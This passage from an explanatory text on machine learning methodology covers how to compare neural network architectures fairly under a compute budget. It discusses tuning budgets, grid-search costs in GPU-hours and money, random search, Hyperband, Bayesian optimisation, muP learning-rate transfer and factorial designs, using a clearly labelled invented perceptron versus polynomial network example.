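Automatic search picks the settings for each trial, but a person still chooses the ranges and decides what to do when training fails. In the invented comparison, that person designed the polynomial network. If they cap the size of each correction to stop that network's training from collapsing, they should try the same cap on the perceptron. A stronger safeguard would be to have a colleague who expects the perceptron to win choose its ranges.

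### A common rule and its limits

Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, set out guidelines from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to select and configure algorithms automatically. They recommend identical tuning budgets and the same treatment for the baseline, whether tuning is manual or automatic. They also advise researchers to standardise the search method and how they choose ranges, justify any exception, and include existing default values in the ranges. These recommendations are based on experienced researchers' judgement rather than experiments, but the cases above support most of them.

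Every architecture also has to be tuned on the same data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that tuning models on test data instead of validation data changed the ranking for 18 of 40 models.

Two of the recommendations can conflict. Eimer and colleagues want identical budgets, and they also want every method to reach the best performance it can. A polynomial network with a narrow window and an extra setting may need 300 trials to get there when the perceptron needs 50. The invented researcher could deal with this as follows:

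1. Run the same small pilot for each architecture, such as 11 learning rates across three decades at one size, and count those trials in the budget.
2. Set each architecture's ranges from its own pilot, using one written rule for both.
3. Give each architecture 100 random trials with the same search program, drawing the degree at random along with the other settings.
4. Record the computing time of every trial, and compare the architectures twice, once at 100 trials each and once at equal hours.
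5. If either architecture's best score is still rising noticeably at 100 trials, extend both searches by the same number.

For the comparison at equal hours, the researcher can use the first polynomial trials that fit into the perceptron's total time, because the order of random trials is arbitrary. If the polynomial network wins at equal trials but loses at equal hours, the researcher can claim only that it reaches higher accuracy in the same number of trials, using about three times the computing time.

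## What a wide grid costs

To compare two architectures at equal hours, a researcher has to know how many hours each grid will take, which depends on the number of runs and the length of each.

### Counting the runs and adding up their cost

A grid with n₁ values on its first axis, n₂ on its second and so on contains

$$\text{runs} = n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_k \times \text{seeds} \times \text{datasets}$$

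because it pairs every value on one axis with every combination of the others. Adding a sixth learning rate to a list of five makes the grid 20% larger. Adding a whole new axis with five values makes it five times as large, and six such axes give 15,625 configurations before anyone repeats a run.

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, tried every combination of values for nine settings of a small two-layer network. The grid had six learning rates, four batch sizes, six widths and three dropout rates for each layer, and two options for each of three other settings. This gave 62,208 configurations, and training each one with four seeds on four datasets took 995,328 runs. This was feasible because the networks were small enough to train on CPUs.

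Even a million runs don't guarantee a well-placed range. On all four datasets, the best configuration had the lowest learning rate in the grid (0.0005) and the widest second layer (512 units), so the grid failed the edge check on both settings. The learning rate may not matter much here, since doubling it raised the error by only 0.7% on the one dataset for which Klein and Hutter give the figure. Halving the second layer's width raised the error by 2.3%.

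The runs in a grid rarely cost the same, so the total has to be a sum. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) gives the formula

$$C = \sum_r g_r h_r$$

where run r occupies g GPUs (graphics processors) for h hours. Each of that study's five main runs took about 18 hours on two GPUs, which is 36 GPU-hours per run and 180 in total.

The formula overcounts when several runs share a GPU, which is common for small networks. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), the elapsed times of ten overlapping runs add up to 105 hours, but the whole batch finished in 11. If all ten runs shared one GPU, they used 11 GPU-hours.

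### Pricing the perceptron and the polynomial network

Suppose the invented comparison uses 4 depths, 5 widths (16, 32, 64, 128 and 256), 5 learning rates and 3 seeds on one dataset. The perceptron needs 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs. The polynomial network also has 4 possible degrees (2 to 5), so it needs 300 × 4 = 1,200 runs.

The polynomial grid costs more than four times as much, because each of its runs is also more expensive. A simple assumption is that a run's cost is proportional to the number of coefficients it trains. By the earlier counts, that is w² between two layers of a perceptron and w²(d + 1) in a polynomial network. For every perceptron in the first grid, the second has four polynomial networks, and their combined cost is

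$$(2+1) + (3+1) + (4+1) + (5+1) = 18$$

times the perceptron's. The same assumption gives the cost of each width:

| Width | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 | 87,296 |
| Share of cost | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 75.1% | 100% |
| Share of runs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The shares are the same in both grids. Dropping width 256 saves three-quarters of the money, but width 16 is so cheap that dropping it saves almost nothing. A researcher whose best network has width 256 ought to try wider ones, but extending the range to width 512 would add a fifth more runs and make the whole grid four times as expensive.

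This arithmetic leaves out the input and output layers, data loading and testing time, and the possibility that some networks may need more passes through the data than others. The figure of 18 falls to 14 if the software omits the constant terms, and to 16 if compute is measured in arithmetic operations.

Hardware efficiency is the largest omission. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and a layer of 16 units leaves most of it idle, so a network of width 16 may take as long to train as one of width 64. In the earlier invented timings, one pass through the data took 10, 12 and 30 seconds for perceptrons of width 64, 128 and 256. The widest took 3 times as long as the narrowest, rather than the 16 times predicted from the coefficient count. If widths 16 and 32 also take 10 seconds and every run makes 30 passes, the perceptron grid takes 36 GPU-hours, with 42% of them at width 256.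 If a polynomial network takes three times as long as a perceptron at every size and degree, its grid takes 432 GPU-hours, or 12 times as much.

Measured training times also grow more slowly than width squared. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports average training times at widths 256 and 1,024. At the larger width, short runs took about 5.5 times as long (17.1 minutes, up from 3.1), and runs with ten times as many steps took about 12 times as long (191 minutes, up from 16). Fixed overheads probably take up a larger share of the time in short runs. A researcher can time one run at each width before committing to the grid, rather than guess.

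### What published sweeps cost

The number of runs in a sweep is a poor guide to how much compute it needs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* has a baseline grid of 2,160 runs, estimated to take 260 to 415 GPU-hours. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) ran 6,400, most of them repeats with new seeds. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), which links two language models through their internal layers, swept 889 layer configurations on arithmetic problems.

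| Study | How the runs multiply | Runs | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* | 48 configurations × 9 tasks × 5 seeds | 2,160 | 260–415 | 0.12–0.19 |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | 20 settings × 5 levels of access × 64 seed combinations | 6,400 | 1,930 | 0.3 |
| *BELDE*, main comparison | 17 networks × 3 repeats | 51 | 205 | 4 |
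| *The Bicameral Model*, layer sweep | 889 configurations, one run each | 889 | 15,130 | 17 |

The studies used different GPUs, so their GPU-hours are only roughly comparable, but the sweep of 889 runs took about eight times as many as the sweep of 6,400 runs. Okpekpe and Orvieto's search, which improved Mamba's results, used even more, at about 20,000 GPU-hours.

These figures also leave out work that never reached a results table. Failed, cancelled and overwritten runs added 448.5 GPU-hours to the audit study's 1,930, or 23%. In *BELDE*, the main comparison used only 19% of the 1,077 GPU-hours, while 58 early runs that settled the design and training pipeline used 51%. *The WidthWall* (2026), a comparison of networks for data about group relationships, used about 60% of its 200 GPU-hours for development, debugging and exploring hyperparameters. A researcher can therefore expect a whole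 project to take perhaps twice the GPU-hours estimated for the final grid.

Development hours affect fairness as well as the budget. If most of them went into the new architecture, it got tuning that the baseline didn't, even if the final grid covers both equally.

The proportion can be higher still in large projects. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Of 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82.2% went on development, which includes hyperparameter searches, failed runs and tests of data mixtures. An earlier accounting, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, put development at about half the cost of training, which would be a third of the total. (The later paper recalls the figure as half of the total. The share rose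 either way.)

### Money and energy

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two October prices for renting Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, and the median advertised price that week was $3.53. At those rates, *BELDE*'s 1,077 H100-hours would cost about $2,950 or $3,800. The two invented grids together take 468 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,280 or $1,650 if the timings came from an H100.

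The layer sweep in *The Bicameral Model* used a cheaper GPU, the L40S. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), a page published by a GPU rental company, lists it at $0.97 an hour on 8 October. The sweep would cost about $14,700 at that price. It would have cost about $13,300 a month earlier, when the company charged $0.88 an hour.

Prices have moved much further than that. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Some prices have risen again more recently. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that one provider raised its rates for selected Nvidia GPUs by 17–21% from 1 October 2026. If a paper gives GPU-hours and the GPU type, readers can work out the cost at any later price.

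To estimate energy use, Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured the power drawn by each GPU, then multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.2 for cooling and other losses in the building. The final Olmo 3 runs used 1.95 million kWh over 1.49 million H100-hours, or about 1.3 kWh per GPU-hour. At that rate, *BELDE* would have used about 1,400 kWh. With the carbon intensity of the Texas data centre where Olmo 3 was trained, that would emit about 470 kg of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as Morrison and colleagues attribute to five weeks of electricity use in one American home.

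The Olmo rate of 1.3 kWh per GPU-hour is probably too high for small networks, which don't keep a GPU busy. *The WidthWall* multiplies 200 GPU-hours by 700 watts, the H100's approximate maximum, and gets 140 kWh, compared with about 260 kWh at the Olmo rate. Its figure assumes maximum power throughout, which is high for networks that mostly trained in under five minutes, but it leaves out the server and the cooling.

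### Configurations, seeds, datasets or size

With a fixed budget, testing more configurations leaves fewer runs for testing new seeds. On its arithmetic problems, *The Bicameral Model* used nearly all of its budget to test configurations. It ran each of its 889 layer settings once, and only ten runs, which took 170 GPU-hours, tested the effect of new seeds.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) devoted far more compute to seeds. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. They trained transformers at 1,736 combinations of network size and dataset, with ten seeds each, and marked a combination as grokking only if all ten showed the delay. Using five of the seeds would have halved the runs and changed 76 of the 1,736 classifications, or about 4%. The changes partly follow from their rule, since each extra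 seed could break a unanimous result. Five seeds would probably have been enough for a broad map of where grokking happens, though anyone interested in the exact boundary would want all ten.

Larger models use up a compute budget even faster. In *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026), a study of mixed optimizers, one training run of a billion-parameter language model took about 140 GPU-hours. A learning-rate sweep on an image-recognition network, with 48 runs of 2.8 GPU-hours each, took about 134. One more seed for the large model therefore took about as much compute as a whole sweep for the small one.

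Here are two ways to spend about 156 GPU-hours on the invented comparison, using the timings above and assuming that every dataset takes equally long:

| | Wide plan | Narrow plan |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 4 depths, 5 widths | Depth 3, widths 64, 128 and 256 |
| Polynomial network | 4 depths, 5 widths, 4 degrees | Depth 3, width 64, degree 3 |
| Learning rates | 5 | 5 |
| Seeds | 1 | 11 |
| Datasets | 1 | 4 |
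| Runs | 100 + 400 = 500 | 660 + 220 = 880 |
| GPU-hours | 12 + 144 = 156 | 95 + 55 = 150 |

The wide plan can support the claim that the polynomial network wins at most sizes on this dataset. It can't support a claim about any particular size. Say the accuracy of one configuration varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 points, so a lead of 0.3 in one cell means very little. But if the researcher fixes the degree in advance and averages the gap over all 20 combinations of depth and width, most of the noise cancels and the standard deviation falls to 0.71/√20, or 0.16. (This ignores the extra luck in picking the best learning rate from single runs.)

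The narrow plan can support a claim that one specific polynomial network beats perceptrons of the same width, parameter count or training time on four datasets. With 11 seeds, the standard deviation of each mean gap is 0.71/√11, or 0.21. That is small enough to establish a two-point lead, but the 0.3-point lead at equal parameter count would still be uncertain. The plan gives no information about other depths or degrees. If the polynomial network happens to do best at exactly depth 3 and width 64, the narrow plan will measure its lead there precisely without showing that the lead depends on that choice of size.

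The wide plan is the better start for a researcher worried about selective reporting, because it tests the choices that are easiest to exploit. The researcher can then add a few seeds and a second dataset for the cells that matter most. Search methods that use less compute would also free some of the compute budget.

### Who can afford the evidence

In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the carbon emissions from training language-processing networks. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they found that a full architecture search for one transformer could emit as much carbon dioxide as several cars do in their lifetimes. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated that this estimate was about 88 times too high, partly because the search had trained small stand-in networks instead of full-size ones.

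In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz and colleagues described the cost of a result as proportional to the cost of processing one example multiplied by the size of the dataset and the number of hyperparameter experiments. They wanted papers to report efficiency alongside accuracy, and warned that rising costs were shutting out researchers without large budgets.

Access to computing is still very uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running nonstop would finish the two invented grids in five days. They would need about five months for the layer sweep in *The Bicameral Model*, about seven months for Okpekpe and Orvieto's search, and 30 years for the final pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model, which took 1.05 million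 GPU-hours. Shared public computing helps some people. A pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that computing resources correlated with national funding and citations, but not strongly with whether researchers worked in academia or industry. A study of published papers can miss projects that were never published because they lacked computing resources. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a later study of papers at leading language-processing conferences, reached the conclusion in its title. That is encouraging for small groups, but citations are a poor measure of whether a comparison was fair.

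Unequal access to computing matters because checking a comparison can take as much computing as making it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without industrial computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. A student who suspects that a published baseline was badly tuned may face the same problem on a smaller scale. If reviewers demanded a wide grid from everyone, acceptance would depend partly on wealth. A fairer rule would match the claim to the grid. A student with four GPUs can make a sound claim about networks up to width 128, but a company that claims a win at every scale should have to run a much wider grid.

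### Can skipping the sweep cost more?

The price of a sweep looks different next to the price of training a large model with the wrong architecture. Suppose the large run costs C, and the sweep has a probability p of replacing the planned architecture with one that needs a fraction g less computing for the same result. The sweep pays for itself if its own cost S is below the expected saving:

$$S < p \times g \times C$$

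For that Olmo 3 pretraining run, C is 1.05 million GPU-hours, worth about $2.9 million at October's rental price. A 10% chance of finding an architecture that saves 10% gives an expected saving of 10,500 GPU-hours, 22 times what the two invented grids use. If the architecture would save only 1%, the expected saving falls to 1,050 GPU-hours, which is still more than the invented grids use but less than a search on the scale of Okpekpe and Orvieto's.

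The values of p and g here are guesses, and the argument also depends on the ranking in small networks holding in large ones, which is far from certain. The optimizer speedups that Wen and colleagues measured shrank as the models grew, for reasons still in dispute. If a sweep picks the wrong winner for the large run, it saves nothing and may do harm.

Developers seem to consider experiments worth paying for. Denain and Wu (2026) examined the finances of three AI companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Morrison and colleagues report their estimate that final runs made up 10–23% of research computing. For Olmo 3's pretraining alone, development took more than twice as many GPU-hours as the final runs. But those hours also included work on data, debugging and failed attempts, so we can't tell from them what a wrong architecture would have cost.

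The argument is strongest for a company about to train a large model, since it pays for the sweep and keeps the saving. When an academic pays for a sweep to publish a careful comparison, any saving goes to whoever trains the next large model.

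## Covering the same settings with less compute

The two invented grids take 1,500 runs, many of them at settings that had no chance of performing well. A researcher can avoid much of this work by sampling the settings, stopping weak runs early, or carrying a learning rate over from a small network to a large one. But each shortcut leaves out evidence that the full grid would have provided, and some favour one architecture.

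### Random search

A grid wastes trials when only some of the settings matter. Suppose a researcher has nine trials to tune learning rate and weight decay, and only the learning rate affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests just three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different ones.

If good learning rates fill 5% of the range, a randomly placed grid finds one with probability 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. Each random trial misses with probability 0.95, so all nine miss with probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63, and at least one hits with probability 0.37. In general, T random trials hit a region that fills a fraction p of the search space with probability

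$$1 - (1 - p)^T$$

For a 95% chance that at least one of T trials is among the best 5% of configurations, 0.95ᵀ must be at most 0.05. T must therefore be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the researcher needs 59 trials, however many settings there are.

The "best 5%" here is a share of the configurations in the range, and their scores may still be far below the best possible score. In the invented comparison, the polynomial network trains well in 10% of a three-decade range of learning rates. If one in four polynomial degrees works, 2.5% of its configurations are good. Then 59 trials have a 78% chance of finding a good one, and a 95% chance requires 119 trials.

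*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with an earlier study that had tuned small networks using grids of about 100 trials. Eight random trials over seven settings, with roughly the same ranges, matched or beat the grids on eight datasets of small images. Between one and four settings mattered on each dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied, so nobody could have designed a good small grid in advance.

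Random search did less well on the harder problem of tuning deep belief networks, an older design with up to 32 settings. An expert had tuned them by combining hand tuning with small grids, using 41 trials on average. With 128 random trials, Bergstra and Bengio did better than the expert on one dataset, about equally well on four and worse on three.

Random trials also have the statistical advantage of being independent draws, as the best-of-k formulas assume. But a reader can't spot a missing random trial the way they can spot an empty cell in a grid. Bergstra and Bengio count it as a convenience that a random search can stop at any time and still be a complete experiment, but this also lets a researcher stop when their favoured architecture happens to be ahead. Fixing the number of trials beforehand, and publishing the program and seed that generated them, removes that freedom.

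They also recommend drawing one random set of the other settings and reusing it for every value of the setting under study. Our researcher could draw ten pairs of learning rate and weight decay and try all ten at every width, so that no width gets better draws than another. The drawback is that a bad set of draws affects every width. If the settings that work for the polynomial network cover 10% of the range, ten draws all miss them with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and the network would then fail at every width where those same settings are the ones that work. When comparing architectures, the researcher should reuse each draw's relative position within each architecture's own range, because the perceptron and the polynomial network need very different learning rates.

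### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, discards the worst and trains the survivors for longer. The original version discards half in each round. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, suggest keeping only the best third or quarter. Here is their example with a third kept and a longest run of 81 passes through the data:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
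|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Passes for each | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Each round uses 81 passes, so the whole schedule uses 405, as many as five full runs. Training all 81 configurations to the end would use 6,561. (Resuming from saved weights instead of restarting lowers the 405 to 297.)

The difficulty is knowing how soon to make the first cut. If training converges slowly, or the configurations score alike, it is better to start fewer of them and train each for longer. Hyperband hedges by running several schedules:

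| Configurations at the start | 81 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes before the first cut | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | No cut |
| Total passes | 405 | 324 | 243 | 324 | 405 |

Together, these Hyperband brackets try 128 configurations in 1,701 passes, as much training as 21 full runs. On three image-recognition datasets, Li and colleagues found that Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search.

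The advantage of using short runs shrinks as the compute budget grows. Klein and Hutter found that Hyperband reached reasonable settings quickly on their own networks but ended up only slightly ahead of random search. In *HPOBench*, Eggensperger, Müller and colleagues compared 13 search methods and found that those using short runs were much faster on small budgets but less useful on large ones.

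Early stopping is also biased against architectures that start slowly. Suppose typical configurations of the invented networks improve like this:

| Passes | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 80.0% | 86.0% | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Polynomial network | 55.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.3% | 92.4% |

A single search over 40 perceptrons and 41 polynomial networks would keep 27 configurations after the first pass, all of them perceptrons. It would discard the polynomial networks before fully training them, even though they reach a better final score.

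Running a separate search for each architecture prevents this, but some bias remains within each search. Short runs favour shallow networks and also large learning rates, which make quick early progress. This does little harm to the perceptron, whose best learning rate is high, but the polynomial network does best with small steps, so its best setting may be dropped at the first cut. A learning rate that falls during training adds to the problem, because a run stopped early never reaches the small steps at the end. Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers change late in training for this reason. A fairer schedule times the first cut to suit the slower architecture and uses the same timing for both.

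Even within one architecture, short runs are more useful for finding bad settings than for choosing among good ones. Klein and Hutter compared the ranking of their configurations early in training with the ranking after 100 passes. The two rankings agreed less among the best configurations than among all of them, because the best ones have such similar final results.

A sweep with early stopping can't show how well each size performs when fully trained, and readers can't tell whether a discarded configuration would have performed best. As a partial check, the researcher can pick a few discarded configurations at random and fully train them. Hyperband's last schedule does something similar by fully training five random configurations.

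### Letting earlier scores choose the next trial

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to decide what to try next:

1. Train a handful of random configurations.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Pick the configuration with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far.
4. Train it, add its score to the data and go back to step 2.

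If s(x) is the unknown score of configuration x, the expected improvement is

$$EI(x) = E[\max(0,\; s(x) - s_{\text{best}})]$$

Suppose the best polynomial network so far scores 92.0%. The model predicts 91.9% for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 91.5% for another, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the predictions are normally distributed, the expected improvements are 0.008 and 0.20 points. The search tries the second candidate, despite its lower prediction, because it has a much better chance of a large gain. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, an early paper on the approach, introduced two search methods based on this criterion.

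Klein and Hutter ran several search methods 500 times each on their stored results. The Bayesian methods did no better than random search at first, then pulled ahead once their models had enough data. But they reached different final results, which Klein and Hutter attribute to differences in the methods' internal models. The choice of search method could therefore favour one architecture. For example, a model built on the assumption that scores change smoothly may suit the perceptron's broad window of learning rates better than the polynomial network's narrow one.

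The trials are also no longer independent. The thirty-first configuration depends on the first thirty scores, so a lucky early score can change which configurations are tried later. Later trials cluster where the surrogate model predicts good scores, so their average depends on the search as much as on the architecture.

Adaptive search rules out the best-of-k integral and the curve of expected validation performance. Picking 100 of 400 adaptive trials at random doesn't imitate a search of 100 trials, because the search would have chosen some of the 100 based on scores outside the sample. The defence against hyperparameter deception, which splits random trials into groups, fails on adaptive trials for the same reason. To measure how much the result varies, the researcher has to repeat the whole search with new seeds, and even ten searches of 30 trials each take 300 runs.

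Bayesian optimisation also leaves much of the grid untested, since it avoids sizes that look unpromising. To test a claim that the polynomial network wins at most depths and widths, it is safer to fix the sizes in advance and use the optimiser only to choose the learning rate and weight decay at each size.

### Carrying a learning rate from small networks to large ones

Large networks use most of a grid's compute, so it helps to tune only small ones. But the best learning rate usually changes with width, so a rate tuned on a small network may not suit a larger one.

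A unit in a layer of width n adds up n inputs. The Adam optimizer moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so if all n changes push the sum the same way, the sum moves by about n times the learning rate. Doubling the width doubles that movement. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, compensates by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the width (it also adjusts the starting weights and treats the first and last layers differently):

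$$\eta(n) = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n}$$

If the invented perceptron trains best with a learning rate of 0.06 at width 64, the rule gives 0.03 at width 128 and 0.015 at width 256. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) proposed tuning a small network and reusing its settings this way. In one experiment in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best rate at width 128 was essentially optimal at every larger width tried.

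*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* estimates that trying seven learning rates at width 1,024 takes 22.3 GPU-hours per architecture, while trying them at width 256 and then training one large network takes 5.1 GPU-hours.

The same study tested transfer on transformers, on Mamba and on hybrids of the two. These are the best learning rates it found:

| Width | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
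|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard scaling | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Mamba, standard scaling | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Either one, μP (before dividing by width) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mamba, rules derived for Mamba-like layers | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With standard scaling, the transformer's best learning rate fell tenfold as width grew, and Mamba's fell about threefold. Mamba's may have fallen further, because its search stopped at 0.003. Someone who tuned both at width 256 and kept those rates at larger widths would probably handicap the transformer more. The original μP worked for all seven architectures in this test, although the theory behind it doesn't cover Mamba. Under the rules designed for layers of Mamba's kind, the best rate drifted.

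This is good evidence for μP with the AdamW optimizer, but it is less exact than the repeated 1.0 suggests, because the learning rates tried were about a factor of three apart. The table also uses training loss from short runs that made about seven passes over a small text collection. Validation loss on that collection was lowest at a rate of 0.1 for μP. On larger collections, training and validation loss were lowest at the same rate in 209 of 218 cases. The best rate didn't transfer for the Muon optimizer with its own recommended scaling.

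Other recent work has found more limits:

- The theory assumes a fixed number of training steps as width grows without bound. As Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out, real runs take far more steps than the network has units of width.
- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer works mainly early in training, and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.
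- *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks for particle physics, reports clear instability when carrying the learning rate to large networks. It also finds that regularisation settings generally don't transfer.
- Researchers still disagree about some of the rules for carrying a learning rate from shallow to deep networks.

A scaling rule may not work for both architectures in a comparison. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, studied nGPT, a transformer variant whose original version doesn't allow the learning rate to transfer across width or training length. Part of their fix was to divide the hidden layers' learning rate by width to the power 3/4, where μP uses the power 1. Tuning nGPT and a μP transformer at a small size, then scaling both up without this change, would have put nGPT at a disadvantage that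 increased with size.

Suppose the polynomial network also needs the power 3/4, but the researcher uses 1 for both architectures. The polynomial network's learning rate is then 0.15 decades too low at four times the tuned width and 0.30 decades too low at sixteen times. In the earlier model, where accuracy drops by 16d² points at a distance of d decades, its accuracy drops by 0.4 and 1.4 points, while the perceptron's doesn't drop. The researcher would see the polynomial network fall further behind as width grows and might report that polynomial networks scale badly.

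Degree needs the same caution, because a rule for scaling width doesn't cover a change from degree 3 to degree 5. For the Fourier neural operator, *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) had to derive a new rule for the number of Fourier modes, a size setting that ordinary perceptrons don't have.

Transfer also leaves the researcher without evidence that each large network had a good learning rate. The researcher can recover some of that evidence by training both architectures at the largest width with the transferred rate, a higher one and a lower one. If either architecture does clearly better with a rate other than the transferred one, both need retuning at that width. The usual quick diagnostic checks whether the values inside the network stay the same size as width grows. It can't replace these runs, because every scaling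 scheme in the hybrid study failed it, including the one that transferred the learning rate successfully.

### Training a fraction of the combinations

A factorial design is a small grid, often with only two values for each setting. Kalra and Barkeshli used one to find out why μP works. In their transformers, μP differs from standard scaling in four ways, so they tested all 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A higher learning rate for the embedding layer, the table that turns word pieces into numbers, accounted for nearly all the benefit. Making only that change to standard scaling gave transfer about as good as μP's.

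In a fractional factorial design, the researcher trains only a chosen subset of the combinations. A half-size design for these 16 would include the eight with an even number of changes (none, any two, or all four). Each change is present in four of the eight and absent in the other four, so the researcher can still estimate its average effect. But this half leaves out the most convincing network in the study, which is standard scaling with only the embedding change. The researcher also can't separate the extra effect of making any two changes together from the extra effect of making the other two together.

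That mixing can produce a false win. Take a half-size design with two architectures, two widths and two learning rates, and suppose that the architectures are equally good. Wide networks reach 92% with the low rate and 90% with the high one, and narrow networks do the reverse:

| Architecture | Width | Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Narrow | High | 92% |
| Perceptron | Wide | Low | 92% |
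| Polynomial network | Narrow | Low | 90% |
| Polynomial network | Wide | High | 90% |

The perceptron scores two points higher only because its runs used both good pairings of width and rate, even though the design tests each architecture once at each width and once at each rate.

Interactions like this are common enough to worry about. In Klein and Hutter's grid, single settings and pairs of settings explained little of the overall variation, because a few combinations of several values caused extremely large errors. Fractional designs are therefore a poor basis for comparing architectures and are best used for screening within one architecture, for example to decide which settings are safe to fix.

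### Reusing published tables

Sometimes another team has already trained the baseline. Klein and Hutter published the results of their whole grid of small perceptrons. Eggensperger and colleagues later gathered that table and others into a library with more than 100 problems. The library includes a newer table of 30,000 perceptron configurations, covering eight datasets, and an architecture table with 423,000 entries. For some problems it also offers a surrogate, a model that predicts scores for settings nobody has trained, though these predictions can be inaccurate.

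If our researcher works on one of the datasets the table covers, the perceptron's half of the sweep requires no new training. It is also well protected against selective reporting, because the scores were public before the polynomial network existed and nobody can drop the unfavorable ones. However, the researcher has to use the table's data splits and training length, and can test the perceptron only with hyperparameter values listed in the table years ago.

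The baseline may also get too many trials. It is unfair to compare the best of Klein and Hutter's 62,208 perceptrons with the best of 100 polynomial networks. The formula for the best of k trials out of N corrects this by giving the average best score among 100 perceptrons drawn from the table.

The researcher can also use tables to test an early-stopping schedule before committing to it, by running it on stored training curves thousands of times and counting how often it discards the best configuration. This takes almost no computing, but it only shows how the schedule treats the networks in the table. No table in the library covers the invented polynomial network, which may improve more slowly early in training than any of the networks that are covered.

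### A cheaper plan for the invented comparison

The plan below combines random search, cautious early stopping and a few full comparisons. It assumes that a pilot has already set each architecture's range of learning rates.

1. **Coarse random stage.** Draw 60 random configurations of each architecture, covering depth, width, learning rate and, for the polynomial network, degree. Train each for 10 of the usual 30 passes, and rank the two architectures separately.
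2. **Refined stage.** Narrow each range of learning rates to the values that did best. Train 20 new random configurations of each architecture for all 30 passes, along with five that the coarse stage would have discarded. If any of the five does well, the short runs were misleading, and both architectures need longer ones.
3. **Matched finalists.** Train polynomial networks of degree 3 at widths 32, 64 and 128, and perceptrons at widths 32, 64, 128 and 256, all at two depths. Each polynomial network then has one rival of the same width and another, twice as wide, with the same number of parameters. Try three learning rates for each finalist, then train it with five new seeds at the best rate.

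The researcher chooses the finalists' sizes and degree before seeing any scores. That makes six polynomial networks and eight perceptrons, with eight runs each. Using the earlier invented timings, the plan costs:

| Stage | Perceptron runs | Polynomial runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse random | 60 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Refined | 25 | 25 | 12.0 |
| Matched finalists | 64 | 48 | 21.1 |
| Total | 149 | 133 | 42.7 |
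| Full grid | 300 | 1,200 | 468 |

The plan requires 282 runs instead of 1,500 (19%) and uses 9% of the computing time. Computing time falls more than the number of runs because the coarse runs are short and the plan trains far fewer polynomial networks, which are slow.

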